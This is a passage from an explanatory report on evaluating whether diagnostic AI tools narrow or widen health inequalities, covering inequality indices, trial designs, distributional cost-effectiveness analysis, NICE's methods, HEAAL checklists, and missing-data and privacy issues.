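| After | 35% | 35% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 35 points | 52.5 points | 0.16 |

The gap between the most and least deprived fifths narrows, but the slope index grows because the second most deprived fifth gained only 5 percentage points while the second least deprived gained 20. The concentration index falls because average treatment rose from 40% to 52%, which makes a similar absolute difference smaller relative to the average. If untreated people are counted instead, the concentration index moves further from equality, from −0.133 to −0.175.

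Such reversals are not typical. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* applied 16 measures to vaccination data from 92 countries and found more agreement than disagreement between them, although the choice of measure sometimes affected the result. Neither index works for ethnicity, because ethnic groups have no natural order. A health service can instead compare each ethnic group with the average or with the best-served group.

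### Attributing a change to the tool

Even a well-measured change may have nothing to do with the software. If a district hires two eye specialists in the year it installs a screening tool, treatment will probably rise even without the tool. To isolate the tool's effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without it.

The most reliable method is to give the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinics, then compare the two groups of clinics on the gap in treatment between deprived and well-off residents. This assumes that there are enough clinics for chance differences to even out, and that few patients switch from a clinic without the tool to one with it. The ACCESS trial instead randomised patients who had already arrived. Randomising clinics suits this question better because a clinic can also use the tool to reach people who would not have come.

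The data have to cover everyone with the disease in each clinic's area, so researchers may need to examine a random sample of residents who never attend. Researchers also have to follow people as far as treatment. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, a study of expert opinion on an AI eye-screening tool, several panellists worried that the tool might identify more people with possible retinopathy and leave them with no way to get care. If a trial ended at the test result, researchers would count the extra cases found as a success even if those people couldn't get treatment.

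A stepped rollout gives every clinic the tool in random order. If 20 clinics install it in groups of five every three months, those still waiting serve as the comparison. This suits a health service that would have installed the tool in stages without a study. Researchers need figures from every clinic at every stage. Because more clinics have the tool in later periods, researchers must also allow for other changes over time, such as a winter in which poorer patients miss more appointments. A short rollout may give misleading results if better-off patients use the tool first and others catch up later, as the inverse equity hypothesis predicts.

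If the tool wasn't randomly assigned, researchers can use difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the gap falls from 30 to 22 points at clinics that bought the tool and from 28 to 25 at clinics that didn't. The falls are 8 and 3 points, so the estimated effect of the tool is a 5-point reduction in the gap. The Johns Hopkins comparison of average testing rates at clinics with and without the tool has a similar form.

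The key assumption is that without the tool, the gap would have changed by the same amount at both sets of clinics. Researchers can use several years of earlier figures to check whether the gaps used to move together, but cannot prove that this would have continued. An event that affects rich and poor patients equally does not bias the estimate, because it leaves the gap unchanged. But a clinic that buys a tool to reach poorer patients may also start phoning them or offering evening appointments, and the estimate would then include the effects of those changes as well as the tool's.

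All three designs need far more people to measure an effect on a gap than an effect on the average. A trial that randomises individuals needs about 770 people with the disease to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in treatment from 40% to 50%. It needs about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting a ten-point change in the gap between two equally large groups. Each group provides only half the data, which doubles the variance of its estimated effect, and subtracting one group's estimate from the other's doubles the variance again. The effect on the gap is also likely to be smaller than the average effect, and detecting a five-point change would take about 12,300 people. If the worse-off group makes up only a tenth of the sample, the numbers needed to detect either change in the gap nearly triple.

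Randomising clinics rather than individual patients usually increases the number of patients needed further, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other. The increase is smaller when measuring the gap between two groups if each clinic serves both, because the quality of the clinic then affects both groups.

In a trial, researchers decide which clinics use the tool, so the results cannot show which clinics would have bought it. A health service therefore needs a separate record of which clinics adopt the tool and how deprived their patients are.

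### Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis

Money spent on a tool could have paid for something else, and the people who miss out may not be those who benefit from the tool. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) takes this into account. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Asaria, Griffin and Cookson, 2015) demonstrates the method on England's bowel cancer screening programme, which posts home test kits to people aged 60 to 74. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year in full health.

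They compared two ways to encourage people to return the kit. A basic reminder to everyone would cost £3.50 per person and raise uptake by six percentage points. An enhanced reminder would cost £7 and raise uptake by 12 points, but would go only to people in the more deprived areas and in areas with the most residents from the Indian subcontinent. The analysis has four main steps:

1. **Describe existing health.** Men in the most deprived fifth of areas could expect about 60 years in full health, and women in the least deprived fifth about 75.
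2. **Distribute the benefits.** Estimated uptake of the kit ranged from 38% in the group least likely to return it to 73% in the group most likely to, so the gains from screening differed too.
3. **Distribute the costs.** Standard screening would cost £72 million over the lifetimes of a million people. At £20,000 per QALY, the same money could have produced 3,600 QALYs elsewhere. Asaria and colleagues assumed that everyone bears this loss equally, so a group with 10% of the population loses 360.
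4. **Weigh total health against inequality.** The reminder for everyone produced 1,000 more QALYs per million people, but the targeted one left health less unequal.

Screening increased inequality because better-off people were more likely to return the kit. The slope index of inequality for years in full health rose from 12.887 without screening to 12.941 with it, and the targeted reminder lowered it only to 12.937. These changes are tiny because one cancer programme has little effect on a gap that develops over people's whole lives.

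The last step needs a number for how much people dislike inequality. A common formula, based on the work of the economist Anthony Atkinson, converts an unequal distribution of health into the equal one that would be just as good:

*h*ₑ = [(1/*n*) Σ*h*^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

Here *h* is each person's health, *n* is the number of people and ε is the aversion to inequality. If ε is zero, only the average matters. Suppose half the population can expect 60 years in full health and the other half 70, an average of 65. With ε at 3.5, this distribution is as good as 64.3 years for everyone, so society would give up about eight months of average life to remove the gap. With ε at 10.95, it would give up almost two years.

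Those two values of ε are estimates of the English public's aversion to health inequality. The targeted reminder is the better option when ε is above 8. *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* estimated ε at 10.95, which favours targeting. A newer estimate of 3.5 would favour sending the reminder to everyone.

Premji, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Population Health and Health Inequality Impacts of the National Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm*, used the newer estimate in a study of another English programme. It invites men to an ultrasound scan in the year they turn 65, to look for a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. These are the effects in QALYs, compared with no screening:

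| Areas | Gained from screening | Lost elsewhere | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived fifth | 244 | 350 | −106 |
| Second | 323 | 291 | 32 |
| Third | 374 | 288 | 86 |
| Fourth | 331 | 212 | 120 |
| Least deprived fifth | 370 | 185 | 185 |
| Total | 1,642 | 1,325 | 317 |

Men in the most deprived areas are more likely to have the condition, but they gained least because fewer of them live to 65 and 67% of those invited attended, compared with 83% in the least deprived areas. Premji and colleagues estimated that these men also lost most from the cost, drawing on research suggesting that other NHS spending does more for people in deprived areas. The most deprived fifth still lost 65 QALYs when the researchers gave every group the best attendance and waiting times found in any group, and 21 when they instead shared the cost equally.

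Screening remained the better policy when ε was 3.5, but it would not be if ε were above about 10. The older estimate of public opinion would therefore narrowly count against a programme that improves health overall. The researchers could not break down every figure by deprivation or check the model's results against national data. Measuring health from birth also makes any programme for older people look more unequal.

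Most published analyses have more positive results. *Methodological heterogeneity and equity challenges of distributional cost-effectiveness analysis in healthcare* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 studies, 24 of which reported an option that improved both total health and equality. In an earlier review, 78% of studies found a favourable effect on equity. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Comes of Age* (Cookson, Griffin and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this may partly reflect a tendency to publish positive results.

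A full distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) needs a lot of data. A simpler version, aggregate DCEA, takes the average benefit per patient and divides the total among social groups according to how much they use care for the disease. This is risky for diagnostic AI because it can miss that a tool is less accurate for one group, or that it brings in patients who did not use care before. Researchers have begun to apply the full method to relevant diseases. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among at Risk Populations* (Stanimirovic, Francis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for a DCEA of eye screening.

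### How NICE uses evidence on inequality

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS in England on which medicines and technologies are worth paying for. In May 2025 it added distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) to its methods as evidence that companies may submit. If a product would substantially reduce inequality, NICE's *Modular update* allows a committee to accept a higher cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) than usual. According to NICE's *Equality impact assessment*, the usual range was £20,000 to £30,000, which NICE expected to raise from April 2026.

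In its *Health inequalities modular update consultation* (2025), NICE confirmed that a committee can also use this flexibility to demand better value from a product that substantially increases inequality. Some respondents feared that this would discourage innovation, while others thought it would be biased to reward reductions in inequality and ignore increases. NICE expects to use the flexibility only in exceptional cases.

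The Atkinson formula gives extra weight to QALYs gained by disadvantaged people, but NICE does not let companies do this. It considers the circumstances too varied for one set of weights and doubts that research will settle on a definitive set. Its committees instead see how the benefits are distributed across five levels of deprivation and make their own judgement.

The most important part of the method for diagnostic AI is its assumption about uptake. NICE's *Support document* (2025) tells analysts to assume that every group uses a technology equally and that the technology doesn't change how many people seek care, unless robust evidence suggests otherwise. This stops companies from claiming gains they can't support. But a portable eye test reduces inequality mainly by reaching people who had no test before, and its maker may not have good evidence of that until the test has been in use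 for a year or two. Even with such evidence, a committee can only recommend the test as an option, without requiring the NHS to send it to the districts that need it most.

The analysis counts savings as well as costs, so if AI reduces the work of reading scans, the analyst estimates who would benefit from the money saved. NICE first assumes that each fifth of the population gets 20% of the benefit, and analysts must also test a version in which the most deprived fifth gets 24%. A tool that saves money could therefore appear to narrow inequality without reaching any new patients, provided the NHS spends the savings on other care.

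Companies have rarely used distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA). NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026) found that committees had considered only two submissions using it by July 2026, both for cancer medicines. For pembrolizumab in cervical cancer, which is more common in deprived areas, the committee agreed that the drug could reduce inequality and that this could affect the acceptable cost. For zanidatamab in biliary tract cancer, the committee judged the effect on inequality negligible. NICE regards the low number of submissions as normal because it never intended DCEA to be routine.

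AI diagnostics usually go through a separate programme for health technology, in which NICE's outside assessors do not carry out distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA), although a company can submit its own. According to the programme's 2026 manual, few trials measure how a test affects patients' health, so NICE asks analysts to link evidence from different studies, such as data on a test's sensitivity and evidence about treatment. Analysts could do this separately for each level of deprivation. But if the evidence linking diagnosis to treatment comes from well-run city hospitals, the model will overestimate the test's benefit in places where patients cannot get an appointment.

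### Predictions made before use

Many hospitals and public bodies rely on checklists and impact assessments instead, because these can be completed before a tool arrives. One of the most detailed is HEAAL (Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle), which a group of US health organisations published in 2024. It is unrelated to Google's HEAL metric. HEAAL guides a hospital through eight decisions, from choosing a problem to updating or retiring the tool, and has more than 30 procedures for assessing accountability, fairness, fitness for purpose, reliability and transparency.

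A procedure like HEAAL can catch mistakes early. For example, staff who have to describe how patients will reach the tool may notice that the only camera is in a clinic with no bus stop. HEAAL also includes monitoring after installation. But a hospital can complete every step without estimating how the gap changed, and its answers about future patients are only predictions.

Predictions about a tool's accuracy are much easier to make than predictions about its effect on inequality, but even they can be badly wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a widely used US program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had passed internal tests, but a 2021 study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed 67% of cases. Its maker has since revised it. In their own framework, RISED, Bellibatlu and colleagues treat the comparison with patients' needs as a warning sign rather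 than a test that a tool can fail.

An inequality index can measure inequality in healthcare only if it uses data about the care patients receive. Ruffle and colleagues applied the Atkinson index and six other inequality measures to the accuracy of brain-tumour software, not to the care that patients received.

Official predictions can be vague. HTN's *NICE launches national health tech access programme to support tech roll out* (2026) reports NICE's view that a pathology technology could free up specialists' time and help to reduce inequalities around diagnosis. This is plausible, since shorter queues may help patients who cannot pay to avoid them, but the prediction does not specify which groups would benefit or by how much. Impact assessment forms can also be very brief. The form for NICE's health technology manual, which NICE signed off in January 2025, records "No issues identified"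 for all the equality categories (NICE, 2025). That may be fair for a manual, which is not used directly on patients, but the same entry for a screening tool would be of little use without later figures.

### Missing data, privacy and cost

Measuring the actual effect requires knowing which group each patient belongs to, but many records lack ethnicity or income, and these gaps are unlikely to be random. If people who distrust the hospital decline to give their ethnicity and are also less likely to return for treatment, leaving them out of the analysis will make the service look fairer than it is. NICE lets committees accept more uncertainty when there is robust evidence that barriers to care or research caused the gaps in the data. This keeps a poorly studied group that faced those barriers from also being disadvantaged by the missing data, but it doesn't show how the group fared.

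The number of people who need care is also uncertain, because NHS databases record only diagnosed disease. If a tool finds cases that doctors in an area had missed, the area's recorded rate of disease will rise, and a careless analyst might conclude that a smaller share of the people who need treatment are getting it.

Filling these gaps requires collecting or linking sensitive information. A health service can link treatment records to census or tax data inside a secure system and publish only group totals. Patients may still object, and a total for three Somali women in one village could identify them. Combining small groups protects their privacy but hides differences between them. Another option is to ask a random sample of patients, with their consent, for more detail.

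Most industry respondents to the NICE consultation raised the cost of this evidence, which would be impractical for smaller companies to produce. Yet NICE's early-use route makes companies responsible for funding the studies that follow. NICE checks on them after six months, after a year and then annually, and it can withdraw a recommendation if a company stops cooperating. A plan for those studies could include results broken down by level of deprivation, but a start-up with one product might not be able to afford them.

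A maker also lacks the data to measure the whole effect by itself. Its software can record how many images it read at each site, how many it rejected and which version was used. But the maker has no record of the people who never came to be tested, and usually doesn't know what happened to those the software flagged. The health service or insurer has treatment records and a list of the people it covers, so it can measure the rest more cheaply, often for several tools at once. Some respondents to NICE made a similar point about existing large hospital and GP databases. The UK's plans for closer monitoring after sale would be more useful if they linked the two sets of records. An outside analyst should then calculate the gap, because a health service or insurer may be as reluctant as a maker to publish poor results from its own programme.

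People often respond to worries about missing data and privacy by proposing monitoring by area, which needs no individual social data. A postcode is enough to place a patient in one of five levels on England's Index of Multiple Deprivation, which combines seven aspects of disadvantage, such as income, education and housing. Health services already hold addresses, the method costs little, and it covers people who would never fill in a form about their income. Few methods are better for a first check of whether a tool is reaching poorer areas.

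Comparing areas can miss inequality between individuals, because many poor people live outside deprived areas and many residents of deprived areas are not poor. Suppose 40% of people with a disease in a deprived area are poor, compared with 10% in a well-off area with the same number of patients. In both areas, 30% of poor patients and 60% of the others get treatment, so the overall rates are 48% and 57%. A new tool in the deprived area then raises treatment among patients who are not poor to 75% but leaves the rate among poor patients unchanged. The area's overall rate rises to 57%, which closes the gap between areas. But across both areas, the gap between poor patients and the others grows from 30 to 36 percentage points.

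Area figures can also miss differences between ethnic groups that live side by side, and NICE accepts that measuring deprivation by area will not suit every disease. A health service could use postcodes for routine monitoring and, every few years, ask a sample of residents about their income, ethnicity and treatment. In the example, a survey of 1,000 people with the disease would include about 250 poor people, enough to show that the tool had not helped them.
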